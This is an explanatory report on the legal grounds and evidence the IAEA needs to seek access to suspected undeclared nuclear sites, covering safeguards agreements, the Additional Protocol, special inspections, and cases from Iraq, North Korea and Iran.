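# Evidence required before compelling access to suspected undeclared nuclear sites

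## Why inspectors need a reason to enter an undeclared site

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to establish whether states are keeping their promise not to turn nuclear material into weapons. Most of these checks happen at sites the state has reported, such as power reactors and fuel plants, which inspectors visit routinely. An undeclared site is one the state has not reported, but where inspectors suspect there is relevant material or activity. To enter one, inspectors have to explain why they want access, and governments have argued since 1991 about how good the explanation must be.

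### What states promise and who checks

The promise comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party undertakes not to acquire nuclear weapons and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements differ little because negotiators start from the same model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under an agreement based on this model, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. Older agreements covered only particular items, often ones bought from a foreign supplier.

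Under the model text, inspectors' task is to detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion by the risk of early discovery. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) attaches some importance to the words "purposes unknown", because they mean the IAEA does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb, which it could hardly ever do. The IAEA has enough to report the matter upwards if it has investigated properly, the state has no reasonable explanation and a weapons purpose is plausible.

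A state's declaration is essentially a set of accounts. Its national system records how much nuclear material it holds, where the material is, and every change in the stock, and the state reports these figures to the IAEA. The state also submits design information for each facility, which the IAEA uses to decide where to take measurements and place cameras. Inspectors then check the accounts against the material at each facility. They weigh and count it, send samples to a laboratory, and calculate how much is unaccounted for in each area.

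The inspectors work for the IAEA's Secretariat, its staff, which the Director General leads. A state may object to a particular inspector, and the IAEA must then propose another. If a problem remains unexplained, the Director General takes it to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that direct the IAEA. The Board can call on a state to take a specific step. It can also formally find the state in non-compliance, meaning that it has breached its safeguards agreement, and report this to the United Nations Security Council.

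The IAEA cannot force its way into a site. The Security Council can impose sanctions or order military action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but any of its five permanent members can veto either measure. "Compelling" access therefore nearly always means pressuring a government until it opens the site.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors visited its declared sites and detected no undeclared material or activity. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA sweeping rights of access in Iraq, and within weeks inspectors began to uncover an undeclared nuclear programme. Iraq had been developing ways to enrich uranium, had experimented with reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel), and was working on the design of a weapon.

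The failure came more from where inspectors looked than from how carefully they looked. As Carlson and colleagues describe it, the system's designers expected a cheating state's secret plants to exchange material with its declared ones, so they focused inspections on anomalies at declared facilities, either missing fuel or material that should not have been there. They realised that a state might run a secret programme with no such link, but they thought that inspectors would then have nothing to observe and that no government would accept "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States". They relied instead on governments, assuming that a state whose satellites or agents detected a violation elsewhere would tell the IAEA, which would then investigate.

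This did not happen in Iraq, or at least not usefully. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the IAEA's team there, recalls that the United States bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim on the third night of the air campaign. The plant turned out to be a major undeclared producer of refined uranium ore, which the Americans had known about but the IAEA had not. Kelley adds that much of what Washington knew about the weapons programme was also available in newspapers and other open publications.

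That last point is slightly at odds with the account by Carlson and colleagues. They hold that the IAEA could in principle have used a special inspection, one beyond the routine inspections, but lacked information specific enough to act on. I think both can be true.

A press report that Iraq is buying centrifuge parts is a good reason to worry about Iraq, but inspectors have to request access to a specific site, and the report doesn't identify one.

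### Correct and complete

After Iraq, the debate centred on whether a state's declaration was correct and complete. Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, defines a declaration as correct if the state has not diverted the material it declared, and complete if the state has no undeclared material or activities. Iraq's first declaration after the war shows the difference. According to Kelley, it ran to a few paragraphs and covered only activities that the IAEA already knew about. Inspectors could have confirmed all of it without learning anything important.

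Checking that a declaration is correct requires different evidence from checking that it is complete. To check correctness, inspectors compare the declared list with what is at the plant, and any mismatch is a finding. To check completeness, they have no list of what was left out, so they must infer from traces elsewhere that something is missing and then work out where it might be. Finding nothing does not prove that the declaration is complete. Hans Blix, the Director General at the time of the Iraqi discoveries, conceded that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities.

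The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) states that the model safeguards agreement covers material a state should have declared as well as material it did declare, contrary to what many people believed before 1991. It attributes the weakness of earlier checks to practical rather than legal causes. Rockwood notes that the agreement's negotiators rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material a state had reported. According to a summary by Carlson and colleagues, the Board reaffirmed in February 1992 that the IAEA may carry out a special inspection anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement if it has reason to believe that unreported nuclear activities are taking place there. The summary does not specify how strong that reason must be.

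Some governments have since accepted that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared work but denied that it may look for them. Rockwood calls this disingenuous, since inspectors who do not look for such signs are unlikely to find them. She worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, so she is defending her own institution's reading, but the Board's decisions between 1991 and 1993 support it.

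In practice, the IAEA draws narrower conclusions about states where it can check less. In 1997 its Board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. The news outlet Sada El-Balad reports in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* that in 2025, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those 138 states. For the other 63, it drew that conclusion only for declared material, because its work on undeclared material was unfinished.

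### What a high bar and a low bar cost

If the IAEA needed something close to proof before it could ask to enter an undeclared site, a careful violator would be fairly safe, because the best proof is usually inside the building. Deterrence would also weaken, since it depends on the risk of early detection. Honest states would also find it harder to reassure their neighbours. As the IAEA observed in its 1995 report, safeguards let a state that has given up nuclear weapons show that its commitment is sincere, and they can show little if everyone knows that inspectors cannot follow a lead.

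Governments have legitimate reasons to object to a very low bar for access. Even at declared plants, the IAEA's model agreement requires inspectors to avoid undue interference, protect commercial and industrial secrets, and request only the information they need. A state can insist that they read sensitive design documents on its own premises and leave them there. An undeclared site may be a missile factory or an army base with no nuclear connection, where the state has more to lose. When South Africa voluntarily opened its dismantled weapons programme to the IAEA in 1993, it still kept its military delivery systems and foreign suppliers off limits. It had recently fought a war in Angola, and because the programme had run while the country was under sanctions, disclosing its foreign dealings could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in South Africa. Kelley, who took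 part in the visits, thinks neither restriction hindered them.

Governments also worry about who else benefits from a visit. By Kelley's account, nearly all the American inspectors on the early missions in Iraq belonged to the US intelligence community, American officials steered the teams with secret information whose source they had disguised, and the findings went routinely to the five permanent members of the Security Council. Iraq, having just lost a war, had no say in this, but an undefeated state can reasonably ask whether inspectors' notes will be used to choose military targets.

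Some leads also prove false. The teams in Iraq brought in a dam specialist to look into rumours of nuclear construction near Mosul, and French military divers searched the Tigris for the water intakes of a reactor supposedly hidden beneath a housing complex. They found nothing in either place. Several samples seemed to incriminate Iraq but had been contaminated at the IAEA itself. Each such error takes up the inspected state's time and harms its reputation, and a hostile government could keep causing them by passing on tips. During a 2012 dispute over how the IAEA evaluates states, several members said they feared political and subjective judgments.

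Governments that wanted to control AI development would face the same conflict over frontier training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models. Rules usually define these runs by their total number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). A regulator could check the runs that developers report but could miss an unreported one, as the IAEA missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear work before 1991. The developer would have trade secrets and perhaps military work to protect from a compelled audit, a legally required examination of its computing sites, records or models.

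### Three questions about evidence

The "evidence threshold" is how strong the evidence must be before inspectors may demand a given kind of access. People who argue about it often have different decisions in mind: whether inspectors ask for access, whether the state must agree, and what other states may do to it if it refuses.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can seek a special inspection when it considers the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for its job. This judgment does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The IAEA must consult the state before its inspectors go to an undeclared site.

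If consultation fails to get the state's agreement, the Board can step in under paragraph 18 of the model agreement. If it decides, on a report from the Director General, that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act without delay, even if the two sides have already begun a formal dispute procedure. The Director General has to persuade a body of governments, with their alliances and grudges, that the IAEA needs the access, but he does not have to show that the state has built anything forbidden.

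Paragraph 19 lets the Board report a state to the Security Council when it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Board need not find that diversion happened, so a state can bring the finding on itself by refusing to let inspectors in. But the Board must weigh how much assurance existing checks provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. The Security Council then decides on any sanctions, and its members have interests that go well beyond the quality of the evidence.

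Both a suspected state and its accusers can do harm by confusing these decisions. A government that answers a request with "you have no proof of a weapons programme" is demanding enough evidence to justify sanctions before it allows the visit that might supply that evidence. Its accusers are also wrong to treat a refusal as proof of guilt, since the state may be hiding a conventional missile instead.

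Iran's dispute with the IAEA in 2026 shows that inspectors can be kept out even when they need no evidence of hidden activity. In June 2026, they were still unable to return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change*. They needed no evidence of anything hidden because they were asking to see uranium that Iran had declared, some of it enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The Director General had told Iran that it could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but the IAEA had still gone nearly a year without seeing the material.

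## Which rule applies, and what it requires before access

The grounds the IAEA needs for a visit depend on what the state has signed and on the kind of visit. Every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must clarify its reports on request, and the IAEA may seek special inspections there. The IAEA can use complementary access, a quicker kind of visit, only if the state also has an Additional Protocol in force. Any state can also invite inspectors without using either procedure.

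All of this goes beyond routine inspections, which the IAEA's model agreement limits to "strategic points", locations inside declared facilities that the two sides have agreed on in advance. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., 2010) shows the effect of this limit at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Inspectors covered three declared facilities there while Iraq was separating plutonium and testing uranium enrichment equipment in other buildings on the site.

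Inspectors have a somewhat wider right of access when a state's agreement is new. To check the state's initial report, they may go to any location where that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. This right lasts only until the two sides have agreed on the strategic points.

### Questions and invitations

The IAEA's mildest step is to write to the state and ask for an explanation. Paragraph 69 of the model agreement obliges a state to amplify or clarify any report at the IAEA's request, as long as the answer is relevant to safeguards. The IAEA doesn't have to suspect anything to ask. But the paragraph sets no deadline, and it applies to reports the state has already made, so it is better suited to an inconsistent figure than to a building the state has never mentioned. To ask about such a building, the IAEA has to rely on the state's general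 duty to cooperate or, if there is an Additional Protocol, on the IAEA's right to raise questions about the much broader declaration the protocol requires.

Former officials who had worked on these agreements discussed that right in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* (2005). Norman Wulf, a former US arms-control official, did not expect a state determined to cheat to let inspectors in, but he considered the right the Additional Protocol's biggest contribution because the Board can draw conclusions from the answers a state gives or fails to give.

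A voluntary visit has no legal trigger. After joining the NPT in 1991, South Africa let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. Before the country admitted to building nuclear weapons, they looked into a test shaft beneath a concrete vehicle-maintenance pad in the Kalahari Desert. Rosenthal and colleagues believe that IAEA pressure to explain the shaft, an abandoned nuclear test building and some gaps in the inventory contributed to South Africa's decision to disclose the programme in 1993.

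An invitation is a weak basis for access because the state can refuse to give one, or withdraw it halfway through, without breaching any agreement. The Secretariat made this point to the Board in 1995 when it argued for new legal authority. It said that states were free to permit extra checks, but that safeguards needed a more stable basis than permission.

### Complementary access

The Additional Protocol supplied that authority. Its negotiators argued a good deal about the grounds for a visit. The United States initially wanted access anywhere at any time. Brazil pointed out that a single Brazilian installation bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, most of which did mainly other work, and that no country would accept inspections of them all. In June 1996 Brazil proposed, with China's support, that inspectors should have access only to resolve an "inconsistency", not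 a "question".

An inconsistency requires two conflicting pieces of information, such as a supplier's record of an export and a declaration that omits it, while a question can arise from a single piece of information that the declaration leaves unexplained. Brazil's position did not prevail, and either ground is sufficient.

Articles 4 and 5 of the Additional Protocol vary the grounds with the place:

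- On the site of a declared nuclear facility, or at another declared place with nuclear material, inspectors need neither a question nor an inconsistency. They may go "on a selective basis" to assure themselves that nothing undeclared is there. They may also check that a closed facility really is out of use.
- At a declared place without nuclear material, such as a research laboratory or a factory that makes centrifuge parts, they need a question or an inconsistency.
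- Anywhere else in the country they need the same grounds, and they may go initially only for environmental sampling, which means wiping surfaces or collecting soil and analysing the particles for traces of nuclear material. If the samples don't settle the matter, inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors.

Even under the least demanding of these grounds, the IAEA has to be selective about its visits. Article 4, quoted in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Inquisitive Inspector*, bars it from checking the state's declaration "mechanistically or systematically".

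The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and what inspectors will do. If inspectors are already on a site for another inspection, two hours' notice is enough to see another building there, and in exceptional cases the IAEA can give less. The IAEA (2014) offers national authorities separate advice on the two kinds of notice, since two hours leaves an official in the capital little time to act. If the IAEA wants to visit because of a question or an inconsistency, it must give the state a chance to clear it up before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose.

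Under Article 5, a state that is unable to provide access to a declared place without nuclear material, or to a place it never declared, must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. For an undeclared place, that can include letting inspectors take samples at an adjacent location. The clause exists because some governments have limited legal power over private property. It does not cover a state that is able to provide access but unwilling to.

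Article 7 provides for managed access. At the state's request, the state and the IAEA agree on limits to access that protect commercial secrets, safety, physical security or information that would help someone else build a weapon. For example, staff might cover a machine or keep inspectors out of one room. These limits can't prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to establish that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity, or to resolve the question that brought inspectors there. A state therefore can't use Article 7 to refuse a visit.

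Richard Hooper, who ran the IAEA programme that led to the Additional Protocol, described to the Pacific Northwest panel how a difficult case might go. The IAEA asks to take samples inside a building. The state says it can't arrange that and offers the ground outside. The samples prove nothing, so the IAEA asks for more intrusive access, and the state replies that the building is privately owned and that it has done all it reasonably can. The IAEA can then request a special inspection, and the state would have to take whatever domestic action was necessary to allow it. Hooper conceded that the process could take a long time because several of the state's obligations to supply information have no deadline.

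Myron Kratzer, who had represented the United States in negotiating the model agreement, found a more basic difficulty. A state hiding a plant won't list it, so the most important places fall under the most heavily qualified clause. Environmental samples are also no use until nuclear material has arrived, whereas inspectors would ideally get there before a plant starts up. Hooper answered that the Additional Protocol's first objective was to rule out hidden work at places the IAEA already knew about. Elsewhere, inspectors would need information to direct them to a location.

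The pattern of visits supports this. Jill Cooley, then a director in the IAEA's safeguards department, recalled about 180 complementary accesses in 30 countries in 2004. Most were at sites with declared nuclear material. She estimated that between 10% and 20% were at declared places without such material, and said that the IAEA had made fewer than a handful of visits to places outside the declarations. These figures are old and from memory, and many more states now have an Additional Protocol. Still, they suggest that complementary access was common where inspectors needed no specific reason and very rare at the kind of site this dispute is about.

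### The wording of paragraph 73(b)

Special inspections are older than the NPT. The IAEA's first safeguards document, from 1961, allowed at most six routine inspections a year at a reactor of up to 100 megawatts, and added special inspections, with no limit on their number, for when six were not enough. In Kratzer's account, Washington saw this as a way to preserve the IAEA's broad right of access under its founding charter, the Statute. "Special" thus first meant anything outside the routine quota, and it keeps that sense in the model agreement, where an inspection is special if it adds to the routine effort or reaches information or locations beyond the normal ones.

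Paragraph 73 gives two grounds. Under 73(a), inspectors may check a special report, which a state must send if, for example, it believes it has lost a significant amount of nuclear material. Paragraph 73(b), which matters more for undeclared sites, applies if the IAEA "considers" that the information from the state "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities under the Agreement".

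The word "considers" means that the IAEA makes the initial judgement. No tribunal has to confirm it, and a state can't defeat it by insisting that it has provided enough information. But that information includes the state's explanations, so the IAEA would find it hard to call the information inadequate if it had never asked for an explanation.

What counts as "adequate" depends on the IAEA's responsibilities, chiefly its duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. A state's silence about uranium that a foreign supplier recorded as delivered could well be a ground for inspection, but silence about a plant that makes rocket motors is not in itself a ground.

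The paragraph doesn't require nuclear material to be present at the place inspectors want to see, because evidence there may help explain what happened to material elsewhere. When the IAEA asked to visit two sites in North Korea, it wanted to sample waste that could show how much plutonium the country had produced.

Outside information, such as a satellite image of an odd building, can be compared with the state's account to show that the state has left something out, but it does not satisfy 73(b) on its own.

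Kratzer's evidence from the negotiation supports this reading. He quoted the official record, in which a Japanese delegate, near the end of the talks, described a series of steps. If inspectors found discrepancies, they could inspect more thoroughly. If that did not satisfy the IAEA, it could add strategic points, and if it was still not satisfied, it could exercise its right of access at any time and in any place. Each step depended on whether the IAEA was satisfied. The statement is stronger evidence because it came from a country that expected to be inspected, since an American delegate might have been expected to favour strong powers.

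### "Rare occasions"

In November 1991, a few months after the discoveries in Iraq, the Secretariat asked the Board in GOV/2554 to recognise these powers. GOV/2554 stated that special inspections could cover undeclared locations as well as declared facilities, and that the Director General intended to use them where conditions warranted. The grounds could come from scientific journals, records of sensitive exports or information that governments had collected "through national means", which includes spying. The paper also said that such inspections were unlikely to be frequent.

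The Board replied in February 1992 by reaffirming special inspections "when necessary and appropriate" and access to "additional information and locations". The decision does not use the word "undeclared", so it covers undeclared places through those additional locations. It also does not contain the "reason to believe" test that later summaries attribute to the Board. The Board left out any mention of other states' information, which annoyed Germany and Belgium, and added that it anticipated that special inspections "should only occur on rare occasions".

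Rosenthal and colleagues point out that this sentence can mean two things. The Board may have been predicting that few states would cheat, leaving little to inspect. Or it may have meant that the IAEA should hold back even when it had something to investigate. Only the second meaning raises the evidence threshold, and nothing in paragraph 73(b) supports it.

The second meaning has largely prevailed in practice. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, officials came to see special inspections as confrontational, to be pursued only if the Director General could put a "compelling case" to the Board. Their example is Al Tarmiya, an Iraqi enrichment plant that at least one government suspected before the Gulf War. They doubt that inspectors could have followed up the lead without much stronger evidence, even if that government had told the IAEA a year earlier. Kratzer complained in 2005 that "rarely"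 had meant zero since the North Korean case. Hooper once spent a couple of weeks with an IAEA veteran trying to find out why special inspections had never become an ordinary tool, and concluded that there was no answer.

### If the state disagrees

Once the IAEA has judged the information inadequate, paragraph 77 requires it and the state to consult "forthwith". Inspectors may then visit additional locations only "in agreement with the State". There is no fixed notice period, but the IAEA gives notice as promptly as possible after the consultations, which normally cover the inspectors' arrival. A special inspection is weaker than complementary access in this respect, because a state with an Additional Protocol has agreed in advance to admit inspectors at short notice, whereas paragraph 77 lets a state decide case by case.

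A state that disagrees about "the need for additional access" can use the agreement's dispute procedures. Under paragraph 21 it may ask the Board to consider the question, and the Board must invite it to take part in the discussion. Under paragraph 22 either side can request arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If a party hasn't named its arbitrator within 30 days, either side may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The same applies if the chairman hasn't been chosen within a further 30 days. The tribunal would decide whether the IAEA needs the access, and its decision binds both sides, so the state could lose even if no one had shown that it cheated.

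Two months could pass before anyone asks the President to choose a chairman, and the model agreement sets no time limit on the hearing that follows. A state with something to hide could use that time to clean or empty a building.

The remedy is the Board's power under paragraph 18 to demand "essential and urgent" action, even while arbitration is under way. The Director General must then persuade the Board not only that information is missing, but also that this particular access is essential and cannot wait. The Board first used the power to demand a special inspection in North Korea in 1993. It set the deadline itself because the model agreement contains none. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran (the JCPOA) tried to avoid this omission by including a fixed timetable.

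If the state still refuses, the Board can find under paragraph 19 that verification has failed. Paragraph 22 expressly excludes this finding from arbitration.

The finding allows action under Article XII.C of the Statute. Under that article, inspectors ordinarily report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it must call on the state to remedy the non-compliance immediately, and must report the case to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not remedy it within a reasonable time, the Board can also suspend technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the IAEA can suspend the state's membership rights.

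Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, concludes from American participants' review of the negotiations that paragraph 19 lets the Board take these steps "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". Under Article XII.C the Board "shall" report non-compliance that it has found, while under paragraph 19 it "may" report that verification has failed. Carlson counts six states that the IAEA had reported by 2022 (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria) and is surprised that it still has no accepted definition of non-compliance.

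### Does the IAEA need proof?

None of these provisions supports a government that refuses a visit because there is no proof of a violation. The grounds for access are a question, an inconsistency, inadequate information, an urgent need or an inability to verify, and the IAEA can establish each without showing that anyone broke a rule.

The argument works better as a description of how the Board behaves. A Director General who expects Board members to ask for a compelling case will not bring them a weak one, and Al Tarmiya suggests how much evidence he might feel he needs. But that standard reflects caution and politics, and a state can't claim it as a right.

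The doubt required before access depends on the type of visit. Inspectors need no particular doubt for complementary access on a declared nuclear site. A special inspection requires a doubt about nuclear material, and the IAEA must take the state's explanation into account and consult before going anywhere. Blix, the Director General, told the Board in December 1991 that the IAEA had to assess a tip from outside critically before even requesting an explanation.

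To request a special inspection at an undeclared site, the IAEA should be able to identify a specific gap in its knowledge of the state's nuclear material, explain why the state's answers have not closed that gap, and say what inspectors could learn at the site. An unexplained shipment of uranium and a plausible destination for it might meet this standard, but general mistrust of the government would not.

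| Route | Trigger | Who decides | Notice | How the state can object | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A report needs explaining; no suspicion necessary | IAEA | None | It can dispute the relevance to safeguards | Further questions or a request for access |
| Voluntary visit | The state's consent | The state | By arrangement | It can refuse or withdraw consent | A formal request |
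| Complementary access, declared site or other declared place with nuclear material | Selective check for undeclared material or activity | IAEA | 24 hours; two hours or less for places on a site during another inspection | It can request managed access | Special inspection or report to the Board |
| Complementary access, declared place without nuclear material | A question or inconsistency | IAEA, normally after the state has had a chance to explain | 24 hours | It can request managed access or, if unable to give access, offer other means | Special inspection or report to the Board |
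| Complementary access, any other place | A question or inconsistency; sampling comes first | IAEA, normally after the state has had a chance to explain | 24 hours | It can request managed access or, if unable to give access, offer a nearby place or other means | Special inspection or report to the Board |
| Special inspection (paragraphs 73 and 77) | A special report, or state information that the IAEA considers inadequate | IAEA makes the judgement; access needs the state's agreement | As promptly as possible after consultation | It can withhold agreement, go to the Board or seek arbitration | Board action under paragraph 18 |
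| Board demand (paragraph 18) | Action by the state is "essential and urgent" | Board, on the Director General's report | The Board sets the deadline | Arbitration does not suspend the demand | Board finding under paragraph 19 |
| Board finding (paragraph 19) | The IAEA is unable to verify that there has been no diversion | Board | None fixed; the state must have every reasonable opportunity to reassure | It can offer reassurance but cannot seek arbitration | Report to the Security Council and other measures under Article XII.C |

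## Collecting the evidence and testing it

Most of what the IAEA knows about a state comes from the state itself. Each year the agency receives around 700,000 accounting entries and 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Inspectors add their own measurements, and the rest comes from satellite images, journals, trade data and information that other governments choose to share. Each kind of evidence has its own innocent explanations, and the IAEA needs to rule out the obvious ones before it questions a state about an undeclared site.

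### Accounts that do not balance

A gap in the accounts can mean that nuclear material has gone missing or that the state held some it never reported, but it doesn't show where the material is. The usual innocent explanation is that the material is hard to measure, since uranium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and every scale has some error. Kratzer told the Pacific Northwest panel that American plants in the 1950s always had material unaccounted for, often quite a lot.

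In August 2011 inspectors measured natural uranium metal and waste left over from old experiments at an Iranian research laboratory. The IAEA (2011) reported 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg the operator had declared, a gap of about 7%. Other governments had told the IAEA that Iranian weapons researchers had kilograms of uranium metal available, so the laboratory was an obvious place to suspect. But the IAEA reassessed the figures in 2014 and concluded that the gap was within measurement uncertainty. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) added that any uranium the researchers might have had would also have fallen within that uncertainty; the measurements therefore could not show whether the tip was true.

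Accounting evidence remains usable as long as the records survive and the material stays under seal, as this material had since 2003. Inspectors can check it against records kept by others. For example, one country's reported export should appear as another's import. Inspectors also compare a state's declared depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because medical equipment may use the metal as shielding. They can use statistical analysis to estimate the operator's errors separately from their own.

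### From a wiped surface to a single particle

People who handle uranium tend to scatter particles that are too small to see and hard to clean up. Environmental sampling makes use of this:

1. An inspector puts on fresh gloves, opens a kit from a clean laboratory and wipes a surface with a cotton cloth. Ledges and ducts are good places because cleaners miss them.
2. The inspector seals the cloth in two bags and labels it with a code. Extra cloths from the same spot allow a second laboratory to repeat the work.
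3. The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna screens the cloth for uranium and plutonium, then sends it to a specialist laboratory, which sees only the code.
4. That laboratory can dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average composition, but natural uranium in ordinary dust may hide a few enriched particles. To find those, analysts transfer the dust to a small disc and search it for single particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across.
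5. They fire a beam of ions at a particle to knock atoms off it. A mass spectrometer sorts the atoms by mass, which gives the proportions of the different isotopes (forms of an element with different masses).

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. A particle with a larger share has been through enrichment, and one with a smaller share is probably waste from enrichment. Uranium-236 suggests that the material has been in a reactor. If the proportions are natural, analysts can look at the particle's shape and chemistry to tell whether someone processed it.

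A particle of processed uranium can establish that the material reached the surface where it was found, but not who brought it or why. It may have arrived on a shoe or on second-hand equipment. The particle also rarely shows when the uranium was processed, because uranium decays so slowly that a single particle contains too little of its decay products to be dated. Plutonium is easier to date. Particles from North Korea showed three dates of plutonium separation, although the state had declared only one.

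Sample results can be hard to interpret, as they were at Parchin, an Iranian military complex. Other governments had told the IAEA that Iran installed a large explosives chamber there in 2000. When the IAEA finally obtained samples in September 2015, they contained two particles of natural uranium that seemed to be man-made. The IAEA judged that two particles were too few to indicate any use of nuclear material.

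The IAEA also used the same samples to test Iran's explanation that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The laboratory found none of the compounds that long storage should have left, and the IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account. This inference is weaker because the Director General and his head of safeguards saw signs of recent refurbishment when they visited the building in September 2015, and that work could have removed chemicals as well as uranium.

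A clean sample is also weak evidence of innocence. Some of the intelligence on Iran described experiments that used lead oxide instead of a uranium compound to avoid contaminating the workplace. A search for uranium would have missed these experiments.

If a result doesn't fit the state's declaration, the IAEA looks for a mislabelled cloth, a laboratory error or cross-contamination, the kind of mistake that had wrongly incriminated Iraq. It raises the result with the state only after these checks. The particles can survive for years, so inspectors can often return to collect more, unless the owner has since stripped the building.

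### Images, purchases and publications

Satellite images show how big a building is, when it appeared and what has changed around it. They seldom show what happens inside, and most construction has an ordinary purpose. At Parchin, commercial images taken after the IAEA first asked for access in February 2012 seemed to show Iran covering the main building and replacing parts of its walls and roof. Iran also demolished five other structures and scraped a wide area of ground. The IAEA concluded that this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. The images couldn't show what, if anything, Iran had removed.

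Old images of a site remain useful after its buildings have changed. In October 2015 Iran disputed the IAEA's pictures of Parchin by producing an aerial photograph. The IAEA then obtained more images from different sources, including a commercial one, and these supported the presence of a large cylindrical object there in the summer of 2000. Comparing images from different sources is a good test of whether an object existed, but it doesn't show what the object was for.

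Purchases can give an earlier warning, since a state has to buy equipment before it can use it. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving about 150 reports a year of nuclear-related purchase enquiries that suppliers or governments had refused. Most of the goods, however, have other uses. Fast electronic switches and high-speed cameras are helpful for developing a bomb and also useful to conventional weapons laboratories. Iran confirmed that it had enquired about one such camera, but said that the enquiry was for a conventional purpose and that it never bought the camera. Even the use of a front company proves little, because Iran's civilian nuclear programme had trouble buying equipment under sanctions and used companies that disguised the final user.

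The supplier and its bank often keep records for years, outside the buyer's control. Investigators can compare the order with the payment and the delivery, then ask to see the goods. A machine in use at a factory that plausibly needs it is better evidence of a legitimate purchase than a written explanation.

Publications last indefinitely and anyone can check them. They reveal expertise and show who has worked with whom, but most are ordinary academic work. Evaluators consider whether the journal is reputable, whether the results contain technical flaws and whether the subject is relevant to safeguards. When the IAEA asked about Iranian papers on neutron calculations, Iran attributed them to a man who had written a doctoral thesis on the subject, and in April 2015 it showed the IAEA the thesis. The IAEA noted that some wording and dimensions in the papers matched studies described in other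 governments' intelligence. The same people may have written both, or a forger may have copied from the published papers, and the match alone is not enough to tell which.

### What other governments pass on

Third-party information can supply details that other evidence often lacks, such as the address of a building or the name of the person in charge. But the source may have misunderstood what they saw, and the government passing on the information may have its own reasons for wanting an inspection. A tip about a location can also quickly become outdated, because the state can move equipment once it learns of the suspicion. The IAEA acknowledges that some of the information it has received was accurate and some lacked credibility when checked.

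Until 1993 several Board members thought the IAEA should not use such information at all. Hooper recalled that satellite images of North Korea, shown at a Board meeting that February, stunned some of them into silence, and that the Board tacitly accepted the practice from then on. The Secretariat promised to give nothing in return and to draw no safeguards conclusion from information it couldn't independently confirm. Hooper stressed that these promises did not rule out taking action. An unconfirmed tip can therefore justify a question to the state, and perhaps a request for a visit, but not a finding against it.

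Kratzer thought the IAEA's own staff should examine each tip, preferably people from countries other than the one that supplied it. He doubted they could do much more than judge whether the tip was plausible.

Third-party information is, as the IAEA says, a very small part of what it holds by volume. But volume is a poor guide to its value in investigating undeclared sites, since hundreds of thousands of accounting entries contain nothing about an undeclared building.

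### How the IAEA compares its sources

Since the 1990s the IAEA has tried to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of plant by plant, an approach it has called the State-level concept since 2004. *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013) sets out the method. Analysts first list every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a bomb, without judging whether it wants one. A country with only a reactor, for example, could divert used fuel and extract the plutonium in a hidden plant. The analysts then decide what would reveal such a plant. They might review the country's published research or ask for environmental samples from its research institutes.

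The Secretariat has an evaluation group, led by a country officer, for every state with a safeguards agreement. Specialists check each piece of information for accuracy and internal consistency, and the group compares it with the state's declarations and everything else on file. If a state has declared joint research with a neighbour, for example, the neighbour's declaration should mention it. When information conflicts, the IAEA raises the problem with the state, often by letter, before deciding whether inspectors need to visit. It reports that this step resolves most concerns arising from third-party information. A division director, a departmental committee and a quality-control section review the group's reports.

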